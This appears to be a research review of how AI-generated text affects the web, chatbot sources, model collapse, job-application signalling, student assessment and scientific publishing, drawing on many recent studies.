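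The accuracy result offers little reassurance because the test was weak. An AI model extracted up to five factual claims from each page, and 50 paid fact-checkers looked them up. Each checked five pages, so the test covered at most 250 pages, or seven or eight a month. If 10% of all claims were false in every month, chance alone would often produce a monthly figure as low as 5% or as high as 15%, which could easily hide a real rise of two or three points. The measure also counts only claims that the checkers could refute, so claims too vague to check don't worsen a page's score.

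There is evidence of worse accuracy in a narrower field, newspapers, where Russell and colleagues found made-up claims more often in AI-generated articles. Also, the survey asked people whether they were encountering more false information, while Dolezal and colleagues checked a sample of what was published. Both findings could be right if false pages attract more readers than other pages.

The other null results are just as tentative. With 33 months of data, a correlation has to reach about a third to be significant, so the 0.24 for style doesn't settle whether there is a relationship. The result for links contrasts with the LinkedIn posts that Wu and colleagues studied, where authors with high AI scores linked to sources much less often. Compression is a poor test of whether a text is informative, because it detects repeated strings of letters, and a paragraph of varied platitudes has few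 more of those than a paragraph of facts.

### Measuring slop in a single text

People can recognise an empty paragraph, but they may not agree on which paragraphs are empty. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 experts in writing, journalism, linguistics, philosophy and language technology what makes a text slop, and reduced the answers to seven faults:

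- **Usefulness:** too little content for the length, or irrelevant content
- **Information quality:** false claims, or bias
- **Style:** repetitive or formulaic structure, incoherence, or an unsuitable tone

Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search questions. They decided whether each text was slop before marking the faulty passages. Shaib and colleagues gave all three the same 45 articles and 10 answers to measure their agreement.

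The editors agreed on which texts were slop about as often as they would have by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 across the three pairs. The editors agreed much more on where the bad passages were. In the articles, 64% to 80% of the passages one editor highlighted overlapped with the other's, depending on the pair.

Editors agreed more on some types of fault than others. On Gwet's AC1, another scale that allows for chance, agreement was 0.75 for false claims and 0.73 for bias, but only 0.24 for relevance and tone and 0.15 for structure. The high figures depend on the choice of scale, as kappa for false claims was only 0.18. Editors marked no false claims in most texts, and the two scales weight agreement that a fault is absent differently.

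A count of slop on the web would therefore depend heavily on who did the counting. Counting false or empty passages is more promising, but the language models that Shaib and colleagues tested could not replace human editors. Given the same guide as the editors, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini labelled between 3% and 8% of texts as slop, while the editors labelled about a third. The models missed roughly nine in ten of the texts the editors had marked. Newer models may do better.

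### Whether AI makes writing more alike

Even good texts can leave readers worse off if they all say the same thing. For *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) paid 379 people to write a short essay or story, alone or with ChatGPT's help. When ChatGPT wrote the first draft, the finished texts varied less from one person to the next. This is unsurprising, since people with the same topic, such as a tax on junk food, all started from ChatGPT's essay about it. Li and colleagues did not report the same loss of variety when people wrote their own text and ChatGPT only polished it.

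Everyone in that experiment would otherwise have written something of their own, whereas many news outlets often print nearly the same report from a news agency. Johansen and Baumann (2025), in *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information*, simulated the effect of AI rewriting part of the news in Denmark. They sorted 104,761 articles from 2022 into 9,267 topics and replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the articles in each topic with AI rewrites of other articles on the same topic. They also ran the simulation without the articles that relied on the national news agency, which left a more varied set.

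When each rewrite had a single source, rewriting made the full set of articles more varied but made the set without agency news less varied. This happened with all three language models.

Suppose ten newspapers print the same agency report and AI rewrites five of the copies. The rewrites may resemble each other, but they differ from the original, so they add variety. If each newspaper had instead sent its own reporter, replacing five of the reports with AI rewrites of the other five would remove five original accounts.

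Johansen and Baumann compared 1,700 articles that journalists had adapted from agency reports with AI adaptations of the same reports for the same newspapers. The AI versions left out 25% of the names of people, places and organisations, while the journalists' versions left out 12%. Across instructions and models, the rewrites that added the most variety also tended to omit the most. A Danish reader who compared five newspapers might find that the articles differed more but gave fewer names to look up.

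The simulation also helps explain why AI text is more positive, which Dolezal and colleagues could not determine. AI articles were slightly more positive than journalists' articles about the same news, so the kind of website that uses AI is not the only cause. The difference was only 0.07 to 0.18 standard deviations, which suggests that the kind of website explains much of the larger gap on the web.

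These newspapers were simulated, and Johansen and Baumann chose the articles to rewrite at random. A real editor would probably copy the most popular articles and might restore a missing name. When they replaced half of the articles in each of three rounds, the full set was most varied after the first round and then lost some of the added variety, because fewer original articles remained for the AI articles to differ from.

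### AI text in the sources of chatbots

Many people now ask a chatbot instead of reading search results. The chatbot searches the web, reads some of the pages and writes an answer that cites them, so a person can take in AI text from a page without visiting it. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They collected 26,266 different sources, extracted text from 73% of them, and ran it through Pangram.

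About 16% of the cited sources were AI-generated. The share was 28% for Copilot, 15% for Gemini, 9% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT. The AI-generated sources came mostly from obscure websites. The 25 most-cited domains, which include Wikipedia and several government sites, received 24% of all citations but supplied only 3% of the AI-generated sources. One of the main suppliers was factually.co, which describes itself as an AI-powered research tool and says on its home page that "Accuracy is hard." Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the pages flagged as AI-generated for a statement about AI use and found none.

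The true share is probably higher than 16%, because Pangram flagged only 69% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishers of AI slop. If all of those articles were AI-generated and Pangram misses the same proportion of AI-generated text among the chatbots' sources, the true share is about 0.16 / 0.69, or 23%. That is close to Visokay and colleagues' estimate of a quarter for all web pages, though the two samples differ in language and age.

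The share of cited sources that are AI-generated depends heavily on the type of question. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026), of the marketing firm Graphite, found that 39% of the sources ChatGPT cited in January 2026 were at least partly AI-generated, and 43% in June. Most of their questions asked for recommendations, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco, and marketers write many pages to appear in the answers. For more general questions, such as how to improve a personal brand, the share was 21% in January and 28% in June. Druck and Smith also used a different detector, GPTZero, and counted mixed texts as AI.

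These studies show that chatbots use AI-generated pages on the live web, but not that this makes their answers worse. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested this with 1,000 questions whose answers they knew. For each question, they collected ten pages through Google, then added up to 20 articles that an AI model had written by combining some of those pages. AI-generated pages then made up 67% of the available pages but about 80% of the top ten results. An AI model that answered the questions from the top results was right 68% of the time before the AI articles were added, and between 68% and 70% of the time afterwards.

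Accuracy held up because an AI judge rated more of the AI articles correct (67%) than of the original pages (52%), presumably because an article that combines several pages is more likely to include the answer. But the AI articles got all of their facts from the originals. A reader who finds the same claim on eight of ten pages may count eight confirmations, even when all eight pages rely on one original and repeat any error in it.

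Yu and colleagues also tested AI articles with deliberately false details. With a simple keyword-based ranking method, these articles made up as much as 24% of the top ten results, and the share of correct answers fell by about 2.5 percentage points. An AI ranking model kept nearly all of them out. The damage was limited because the answering model hardly ever cited the false articles.

### When a chatbot's answers become its sources

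A published article based on a chatbot's answer may become a source for the chatbot's next answer. Druck and Smith simulated this loop. They had a language model answer a question ten times from the same set of web pages. They then had the model turn one answer into an article, replaced one of the pages with it, and asked the question again. In a more realistic version, they added the article to the original pages, and a search tool chose which passages the model saw.

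Ten answers to the same question normally differ. In one simulation, which asked for the best streamers on the video site Twitch, some names at first appeared in all ten answers and others in only one or two. After five rounds, every name appeared either in all ten or in none. In another simulation, the game *Half-Life* was in every list of the best video games at first but had disappeared by the tenth round. The ten answers ended up essentially the same in 80% of 1,528 simulations. This did not happen when Druck and Smith added no articles by the model.

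Nine runs of the Twitch question ended with different lists, so luck partly determined who stayed on the list, and the loop does not settle on the best answer. The process was also quick, because the models cited their own articles more often than other pages of similar quality. For questions that asked for a list, all ten answers named exactly the same items in 3% of cases at the start and in 23% after one article had replaced a source.

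The simulations leave out the different answers that people and other AI models would keep publishing on the real web. They also assume that somebody publishes an article based on the model's answer in every round. Chatbots have been observed citing AI text on the live web, but their convergence on one answer has so far been observed only in simulations.

### Model collapse

A similar loop can occur when new models train on text that earlier models wrote. This can lead to model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy caused partly by random sampling error.

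Suppose a model trains on 100 recipes, 2 of them for a rare dish. It learns the proportions perfectly and writes 100 new recipes, each with a 2% chance of being for that dish. On average 2 of them will be, but the chance that none are is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If none are and the next model trains only on the new recipes, the dish is gone for good. If only one is, the chance of losing the dish in the next round rises to 37%.

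A lucky batch might include four instead, so the dish can recover from a low number, but it cannot return once a batch includes none. After five rounds, the dish has disappeared in just over half of cases, and after ten, in about 70%. In the very long run, it disappears 98% of the time, and in the other 2% it replaces every other recipe. The model in this example made no mistakes. Real models add errors because they cannot represent everything in their training data and do not perfectly learn what they could represent.

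The outcome is different if each new batch is added to the earlier recipes instead of replacing them, because the two original recipes for the rare dish stay in the training data. If the first batch has none, the second model trains on 200 recipes, 2 of them for the rare dish, and has a 63% chance of writing at least one among the next 100. Later batches also matter less, because each is a smaller part of the total. The second set of 100 is half of the data when it is added, the third is a third, and so on. The squared errors they add shrink in proportion to 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Those fractions never add up to more than 0.65, so any number of rounds adds less squared error than a single round of replacement.

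Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse famous with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment from an earlier version of that work. A small language model was trained on Wikipedia text, and each later model was trained on text generated by the one before it. The later models' errors in predicting real text rose at first, then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later models also began to generate sentences that the first would never have produced.

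Schaeffer and colleagues object that experiments of this kind throw away all the real data after the first round, which no AI company has any reason to do. They cite a 2024 study by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who kept the original data, added to it, and concluded that this "avoids model collapse and does not merely delay it."

Researchers disagree partly because they define model collapse differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, a face-image generator was repeatedly trained partly on its own output. Its error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped growing. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had increased. Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because the error did not keep increasing.

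The most alarming result comes from the strictest definition of collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026), a thesis partly about model collapse, describes other researchers' proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grows. This doesn't contradict the finding about keeping the original data, because a model can stop improving without getting worse from one generation to the next. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves consider the loss of rare material a real threat, particularly to groups about whom little has been written.

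Most of the theory also assumes a single line of models, each trained on the output of the last, but *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) points out that in practice thousands of models share and add to the same data. In a mathematical study of such networks, *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model avoids collapse even if it trains only on synthetic data, as long as the data comes from stable sources. One unstable source can spread collapse to every model downstream of it. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that a variety of models reduces the loss. If most AI text comes from a few popular chatbots, there may be less variety than the number of models suggests.

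None of these studies documents the collapse of a commercial model. Bestvater and colleagues note that Common Crawl's archive of the web goes back to 2008, so developers can still get pages from before ChatGPT. But those pages contain nothing about newer subjects, such as a medicine approved in 2026. For these, developers have to use imperfect filters to choose among recent pages, roughly a third of which show signs of AI.

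*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found a page of automatically generated nonsense in FineWeb, a public collection of training text made from Common Crawl. The page came from Nepenthes, a tool some website owners use to trap AI companies' crawlers in a maze of such pages. One sentence, about the Red Sox and the Dutch, ends "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas." FineWeb's language filter had rated the page as English with 98.5% confidence. A reconstruction of FineWeb's filters rejected 97% of Nepenthes pages. An AI-written page that gets the dose of a new medicine wrong would be harder to filter out, because its sentences make sense.

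## Writing as evidence of effort: job applications and schoolwork

Employers and teachers read many texts mainly to learn about the person who wrote them. A teacher who sets an essay on the causes of the First World War already knows the causes, and an employer reading a cover letter already knows what the job involves. If a model writes the essay or the letter, the reader may learn nothing about the student or applicant from it, even if it is accurate, relevant and pleasant to read.

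### How a costly letter sorts applicants

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained how an action can reveal a person's quality simply because it is harder for some people than for others. Economists have mostly used his model to study education, but it also applies to cover letters.

Suppose a letter tailored to one particular job takes a strong applicant 1 unit of time and effort and a weak applicant 5, perhaps because the weak applicant has to look up half the terms in the advertisement. An interview is worth 3 units to either of them, and the employer interviews everyone who sends a tailored letter. The strong applicant gains 2 units by writing, while the weak applicant would lose 2, so only strong applicants write. The employer can then safely interview everyone who wrote, even without learning anything from the contents of the letters.

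If AI cuts the effort of writing a tailored letter to 0.1 for both strong and weak applicants, everyone writes one. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are strong. The employer used to receive 20 letters, all from strong applicants, and now receives 100, including 80 from weak applicants. With time for only 20 interviews, the employer might as well choose at random. But each applicant still has a reason to write, because a one-in-five chance of an interview is worth 0.6 and the letter takes only 0.1 in effort. The economist Judd Kessler says the tailored letter has become "a prerequisite rather than a differentiator".

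The employer could respond by demanding more impressive letters. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, shows why this can leave strong applicants worse off even if it works. Suppose each unit of quality in a letter takes a strong applicant 1 unit of effort and a weak one 5. Requiring a letter of quality 0.6 is enough to deter weak applicants, since it would take them 3 units of effort, and it takes a strong applicant 0.6. If AI lowers the effort per unit of quality to 0.5 for strong applicants and 1 for weak ones, the employer has to require a letter of quality 3 to deter weak applicants, which takes a strong applicant 1.5 units of effort. The strong applicant's total effort has more than doubled even though AI halved the effort per unit of quality, and the employer knows no more than before.

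Employers can also ask for evidence that AI cannot easily supply, such as a supervised work trial, but they can run only a limited number of these. In Vaccari's model, being able to collect more of this evidence usually helps, but it can backfire if it leads the AI provider to switch from selling mainly to strong applicants to helping weak ones imitate them. This possibility is theoretical, and nobody has yet observed it.

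The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan believes the problem goes far beyond hiring. His *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* lists 50 kinds of message that AI has made much easier to send, including insurance claims, recommendation letters, scholarship essays and first messages on dating apps. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* likewise argues that older systems relied on the difficulty of writing to limit how much they received. That difficulty also sorted the people who sent the messages, and an organisation can lose one benefit without the other. A school class still hands in 30 essays, for example, however easy they are to write, but the essays may reveal less about which students made an effort.

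The evidence for the 50 cases varies in quality, and Narayanan marks some of it as unverified or as coming from companies with something to sell. He rates a study of cover letters as the best evidence on the list.

### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short remote jobs. In April 2023, the site gave subscribers to its more expensive plans a button that wrote an application letter for a given job. Employers could not see who had used it. Cui and colleagues analysed more than 5 million letters for over 100,000 programming and marketing jobs between January and September 2023. They measured how tailored each letter was by how closely its distinctive words matched those in the job description. Before the button existed, a letter one standard deviation more tailored than another had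 a 17% better chance of winning the job.

The button made letters much more tailored, especially for workers who had written generic ones before. Workers whose earlier letters were one standard deviation more tailored than average gained only about half as much as the average worker. The gap between good and bad letters therefore narrowed, as in the Spence model example.

Employers reacted within a month. The link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The link between callbacks and the site's reputation score, which is based on past work and reviews, became 22% stronger. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by about half among employers who had hired on the site before, and by a little over a quarter among the others.

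The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the button and by 36% for letters written without it. Some workers in the second group may have used ChatGPT, which the site could not record. But if most of them wrote their own letters, tailoring helped them about a third less because other people had started using AI.

It is less clear whether AI helped the applicants who used it. An earlier version of the study, which Narayanan quotes, estimated that using AI raised the chance of a callback by 51%. The revision of November 2026 lowers this to 44% and calls the result only suggestive. The estimate assumes that callbacks for workers with and without access to the button would otherwise have followed the same trend, and fairly small departures from this could explain the whole effect.

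Cui and colleagues found no change in wages, or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or finished work. One reason may be that letters had never had much influence on employers. Even before the button was introduced, tailoring explained less than 0.03% of the variation in callbacks. But any single feature of an application would explain little when only about 7% of applications get a callback.

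Effort may still help applicants win jobs. Most workers who used the button sent the letter within a minute, but when the same worker spent about three minutes longer on editing, the chance of winning the job was higher by about two thirds of the average chance. Cui and colleagues caution that the extra editing may not be the cause, since people probably spend more time on the jobs that suit them best.

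### Who loses when letters stop informing

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs on the same site, from 2021 to mid-2024. They had a language model score each application on nine questions, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the job description. Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as bidding $26 less, and the score also predicted whether the applicant would complete the job. Applicants spent an average of only a minute and a half reading the description and writing, so even a little effort was evidently enough to distinguish them.

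After language models became common, a high score no longer predicted that the worker would complete the job. Among letters written with the site's own tool, higher scores were even associated with less time spent.

Galdin and Silbert then modelled the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from written applications. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. More able workers tended to need higher pay, so they lost out when employers had to choose mainly on price. Employers were hardly affected, because lower wages roughly made up for hiring weaker workers.

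In this model, the other visible facts about workers, including their reputation on the site, explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. This can be true even though Cui and colleagues found that employers switched to reputation and went on hiring as often as before. The same number of jobs can go to different people, and whether a job was finished is a crude measure of how well somebody did it. The simulation also probably overstates the loss, because employers in it cannot replace the letters with something new, such as a short test.

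The estimates also depend on how the model defines ability. Galdin and Silbert could not test the workers, so they inferred ability from each worker's asking price and time spent applying. A worker who wrote a longer application because they had a free afternoon could therefore count as more able.

The number of applications also grew. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, and each application's chance of success fell by 55%. AI may not be the only reason. Cui and colleagues saw no large increase after the button appeared, possibly because the site limits how many bids each worker can make, a protection that employers who accept unlimited applications don't have.

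### Ability or polish

Some of the lost signals may not have been worth keeping. A graduate whose parents edit every application may send a better letter than an equally good programmer writing in a second language. Cui and colleagues cite an earlier study by Emma Wiles and others, in which a tool that mainly corrected spelling and grammar helped job seekers get hired without reducing their employers' satisfaction. This suggests that employers had been rejecting people for mistakes that did not matter to the job.

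Tailoring is harder to dismiss as polish than good grammar is. Somebody who has read a job description carefully has already done a small part of the job, and Galdin and Silbert found that tailored applications predicted whether applicants would finish the work. AI improves both the grammar and the tailoring at once.

Whether hiring becomes fairer also depends on what employers use instead of writing. A work history is difficult to fake, but newcomers don't have one. In Galdin and Silbert's data from before ChatGPT, 71% of applicants had never won a job on the site. Cui and colleagues warn that losing writing as a signal could be worse for first-time job seekers and college applicants, who may have little else to show. A paid trial lets newcomers compete on ability, but the employer has to fund and supervise it.

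### How many students use AI

A school essay gives the student practice as well as giving the teacher evidence of effort. A student who hands in an AI-written essay misses that practice, whatever grade it gets, while a freelancer who gets a job with an AI-written letter can still do the job well.

Most students now use AI for schoolwork in some way. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) reports on a RAND survey of American students from middle school to college. According to MeriTalk SLG, 62% of the 1,214 respondents used AI for homework in December 2025, up from 48% in May, and 67% thought that more use of it for schoolwork harms critical thinking. *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork* (Angelo, 2026) gives a figure of 54%, from a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers in September and October 2025. Education Week (2026) describes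 two more surveys, of 3,000 secondary students in late 2025 and 1,017 teenagers in spring 2026, and also reports that most teens use AI for schoolwork.

Using AI for schoolwork is not necessarily cheating. In the Pew survey, 10% of teenagers relied on chatbots for all or most of their schoolwork (Small, 2026, *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now 'Normal'*). Nearly 60% said that students at their school often cheat with AI, but a single student who is known to cheat could lead many schoolmates to give that answer.

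British undergraduates use AI even more. *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) found that the share who used generative AI for assessed work had risen from 53% to 88% in a year. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) put the share at 94%, based on 1,054 full-time students in December 2025. The most common use was getting a concept explained (61%). A quarter had included AI-generated text after editing it, and 12% had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work, up from 8% a year earlier and 3% the year before that.

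The 12% figure is an uncertain guide to misconduct. Some of these students may have had permission to paste text, and other students may not have admitted to it in the survey. The figure also includes anyone who has ever done it, so the share of essays with pasted text could be much lower.

### Exam answers that nobody questioned

In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) tested whether teachers notice AI-written work, which surveys cannot show. They entered 63 sets of answers from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in take-home psychology exams at the University of Reading. For each question, they gave GPT-4 a standard instruction and submitted the result under an invented student's name without editing the wording. The markers, who also had 1,134 real submissions to grade, did not know about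 the experiment.

The markers raised no concern about 94% of the AI submissions. On average, these earned about half a grade boundary more than the students' submissions. Students could also have used AI in these exams, so the comparison may not be purely between human and AI work. The test measured how often busy markers become suspicious during normal marking, and they might have caught more if someone had warned them.

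GPT-4 is now several generations old, and its successors can handle much harder exams. In spring 2026, Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, gave his advanced class in mathematical economics a take-home midterm for the first time, after a deadly shooting on campus the previous December. The average score was 96, and nearly half the students got 100. Past averages had ranged from the 60s to the 80s, according to *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* (Svrluga, 2026) in the *Washington Post*.

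The College Fix's *Brown University professor bans take-home exams after mass cheating* (2026) reports that the professor, Serrano, has given up take-home exams. He and his teaching assistants gave the students' exam to ChatGPT, which produced an oddly convoluted proof for a problem that has a straightforward direct one. Numerous students had done the same. Serrano said it was "basically impossible" to explain the data without massive cheating. The students could conceivably have copied the proof from one another, but it probably started with a chatbot. High scores alone would be weak evidence, since students at home can look things up, take their time or ask each other.

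The episode shows that a demanding subject and a selective university are not enough to prevent cheating. But it was not a controlled experiment like the one at Reading, and nobody knows exactly how many students cheated.

### Marking time and false accusations

AI makes each student essay harder to interpret, though it doesn't give teachers more essays to mark in the way it gives employers more letters to read. Suppose a lecturer spends 20 minutes on each of 250 essays, or 83 hours in total. If students pasted 30 of them from a chatbot, the lecturer spends 10 of those hours giving corrections and encouragement on work the students didn't write. The other 220 essays also become harder to judge, because the lecturer can no longer take a clear paragraph as proof that the student understood the subject. Chatbots also remove the muddled writing that used to show where a student needed help.

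Checking a suspicion takes longer still. A lecturer can compare an ordinary plagiarised essay with its source, but an AI-generated essay has no original. The lecturer has to look at the student's earlier work, ask questions about the essay and perhaps prepare a case for a hearing. If each check takes two hours, ten suspicions add 20 hours of work, whether or not they are justified.

Detectors are quick, but they sometimes flag honest work. If the false positive rate is 1% and errors are independent, a student who writes 30 essays during a degree without any AI has a 26% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99^30). The errors probably aren't independent, because a student whose natural style resembles a chatbot's may be flagged repeatedly while most others never are. Fewer students would then be falsely flagged, but those who are would be worse off, because repeated flags look like stronger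 proof. Scarfe and colleagues cite evidence that detectors flagged non-native writers of English more often.

In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, 42% of students said the possibility of being accused of cheating made them less likely to use AI, down from 53% a year earlier. Some students who avoid AI also worry about being accused. One described "the anxiety of avoiding certain words in essays" in case they looked machine-made. Detectors can therefore make honest writing worse even if nobody is accused. Other students complained that classmates who used AI were getting better marks, an unfairness that will grow if universities simply stop checking.

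### Changing the assessment

Many universities have responded by changing what they ask students to do. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, 65% of students agreed that assessment had changed a lot because of AI, up from 56% in 2025. The main options have different weaknesses:

| Response | Cost to staff | Fairness | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised exams | Rooms and invigilators | Same conditions for all, but harder for students with some health problems or outside duties | Strong for unaided work, weak for long research |
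| Oral exams | Perhaps 15 minutes per student | Helps students who speak confidently | Strong, if the examiner asks follow-up questions |
| Drafts and version histories | A few extra minutes per essay | Awkward for students who write on paper | Weak, because a student can retype an AI answer |
| Permitted AI use | New tasks and training | Depends on equal access to good tools | Shows skill with AI, but little about unaided ability |
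| AI marking | Saves most of the marking time | Treats everyone alike, including any bias | Does not show who wrote the essay |

Supervised exams are the obvious choice for a course like Serrano's, and the closest thing in education to Vaccari's supervised work trial. But Scarfe and colleagues point out that these exams partly measure memory, and that take-home exams are easier for students with mental health conditions or other responsibilities. Supervision is also getting harder because of devices such as the innocent-looking calculators with cameras that Svrluga mentions.

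Oral exams can take less staff time than marking the essays they replace, despite their reputation for being too expensive. Examining 250 students for fifteen minutes each takes 62.5 hours, compared with 83 hours of marking in the example above. A second examiner would raise the total to 125 hours, and most departments couldn't manage an oral exam on top of every essay.

Questioning a random tenth of the students about each essay would take less time, just over six hours. A student who pasted eight essays in a row would have a 57% chance of being questioned at least once. Because students are chosen at random, being questioned is not an accusation, and it gives honest students a chance to show what they know.

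Students sometimes ask for stricter tests. *Experiences of nursing and medical students with the use of Artificial Intelligence* reports on focus groups and interviews in Uganda in which students suggested that their teachers replace online tests with practical exams, oral exams and questions about realistic cases. Practical and oral exams would probably help. Questions about cases would not help much on their own, because current models can answer them too.

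Stephenson and Armstrong recommend that some assessments exclude AI and others expect students to use it. This makes the rules clear, and many students will need to work both with and without AI in their jobs. But permitting AI creates a new inequality if some students have better tools or more practice. In their survey, 59% of students from households in the higher social grades used AI to generate text, compared with 51% of those from the lower grades, even though ChatGPT has a free version. Stephenson and Armstrong want universities to provide any tools that give students an advantage.

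AI marking could give students feedback within minutes and free the lecturer to talk to them, which might be a good trade if the lecturer does spend the time that way. But the language models that Shaib and colleagues tested were poor substitutes for human editors. And if one chatbot writes the essay and another grades it, neither the student nor the lecturer has to think about the subject.

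## Scientific papers and peer review

Most peer reviewers are unpaid and review papers in time they could spend on research. They also write papers, so a tool that helps all researchers write faster also gives them more papers to review.

How much checking a paper gets depends on where its authors send it. Authors post papers on arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that a submission is a scholarly paper in the right category, but they don't judge whether it is correct. A journal editor sends promising submissions to a few outside experts and may ask for several rounds of revision. Computer scientists rely more on conferences, which collect thousands of papers by one deadline and decide on all of them within a few months.

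The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 papers for 2026, nearly four times as many as in 2023, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Its reviewers wrote about five reviews each. Many had to review because the conference required it of qualified authors.

The organisers of another large conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), say that reviewers judge both correctness and significance. Correctness is mostly objective but can take a huge amount of work to verify. Significance depends on a research community's shared taste in problems.

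### Whether researchers who use AI publish more

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science). They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, then used the differences in word frequency between the originals and the rewrites to estimate how much of each later abstract AI had written. They counted an author as an AI user from the month of their first abstract with an estimated AI share above a threshold, and compared the change in that author's output with the change for similar authors who never crossed it.

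By this measure, AI users posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. The increase ranged from 23.7% for arXiv authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89.3% for bioRxiv authors with Asian names at Asian institutions.

These figures are probably too high. In *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) showed that the method can produce an apparent increase when output hasn't changed. Suppose an author posts two papers a month on average, at random times, and a detector flags 20% of all papers at random. In the month before the first flag, the detector must have flagged nothing, which is more likely the fewer papers the author posted. These months average only 1.6 papers. Later months average 2 again, so the author's output seems to rise by 25%. If the detector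 flags a share p of papers, output seems to rise by 1/(1 − p) − 1. When Renault and colleagues flagged any abstract containing the word "data", "paper" or "find", they got about the same increase as with an AI detector.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, reply that the distortion is real but too small to explain the whole association. They identified AI users from abstracts posted in 2023, then compared the same people's output in the first halves of 2022 and 2024. Their output rose by 17% to 25%, depending on the threshold, though other changes over those two years could have contributed. A more cautious comparison, with a control group that included people who started using AI later, found an increase of about 7%. AI users do seem to have published more, but by much less than the original figures suggest, and Kusumegi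 and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the increase.

### Writing in a second language

The large increase for authors with Asian names is the main evidence that AI helps people who write in a second language. That increase may be especially exaggerated, because the distortion grows with the share of papers the detector flags, and it probably flags a larger share of papers by people who rely on AI for their English.

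Still, the benefit is plausible. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) mentions an experiment in which economists rated working papers higher when their language had been edited. Polished English evidently helped researchers, as it helped job seekers. AI may also help researchers find work they would have missed. After Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its Bing search engine, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26% more often, relative to people who came from Google.

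Fluent prose has become a less reliable sign of good research, just as it has of good job applicants. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of each abstract by the length of its sentences and words, and checked whether the preprint had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI use, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal.

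This result doesn't depend on when an author started using AI, so the objection from Renault and colleagues doesn't apply to it. Reviewers were less likely to approve the complex AI-assisted papers, which suggests that the prose didn't entirely fool them. A journalist or a researcher from another field who skims the abstract is easier to mislead.

### The surge on arXiv in 2026

Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, did not use AI detectors. He modelled arXiv's monthly totals with a steady growth rate, an adjustment for each calendar month and the number of weekdays, then searched for dates when a change in the growth rate would best fit the data.

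Apart from the pandemic, he found a change in mid-2022 and another between December 2025 and February 2026. The 2022 change came from a boom in AI research. Outside computer science, submissions kept growing at about 8% a year until late 2025, so chatbots had no visible effect on the number of submissions there in their first three years. This is another reason to doubt the larger estimates of how much AI had raised output by 2024. From December 2025 to September 2026, submissions outside computer science were 17% above their earlier trend. This second change came a few months after AI companies released models that could carry out long research tasks with little supervision.

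The increase was largest in fields where people can do all their research at a desk. Mathematics was 27% above trend and astrophysics 9%, while quantitative biology fell below its trend. In high-energy physics, theorists' submissions grew by 21.6% in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 4.3% in the same months of 2025. Growth in experimental papers slowed from 13.8% to 10.6%.

Mathematics papers without a computer science listing rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. Mathematicians can ask a chatbot for a proof, so AI may have contributed to this rise even though a survey had found that they were the slowest to adopt a popular AI programming tool.

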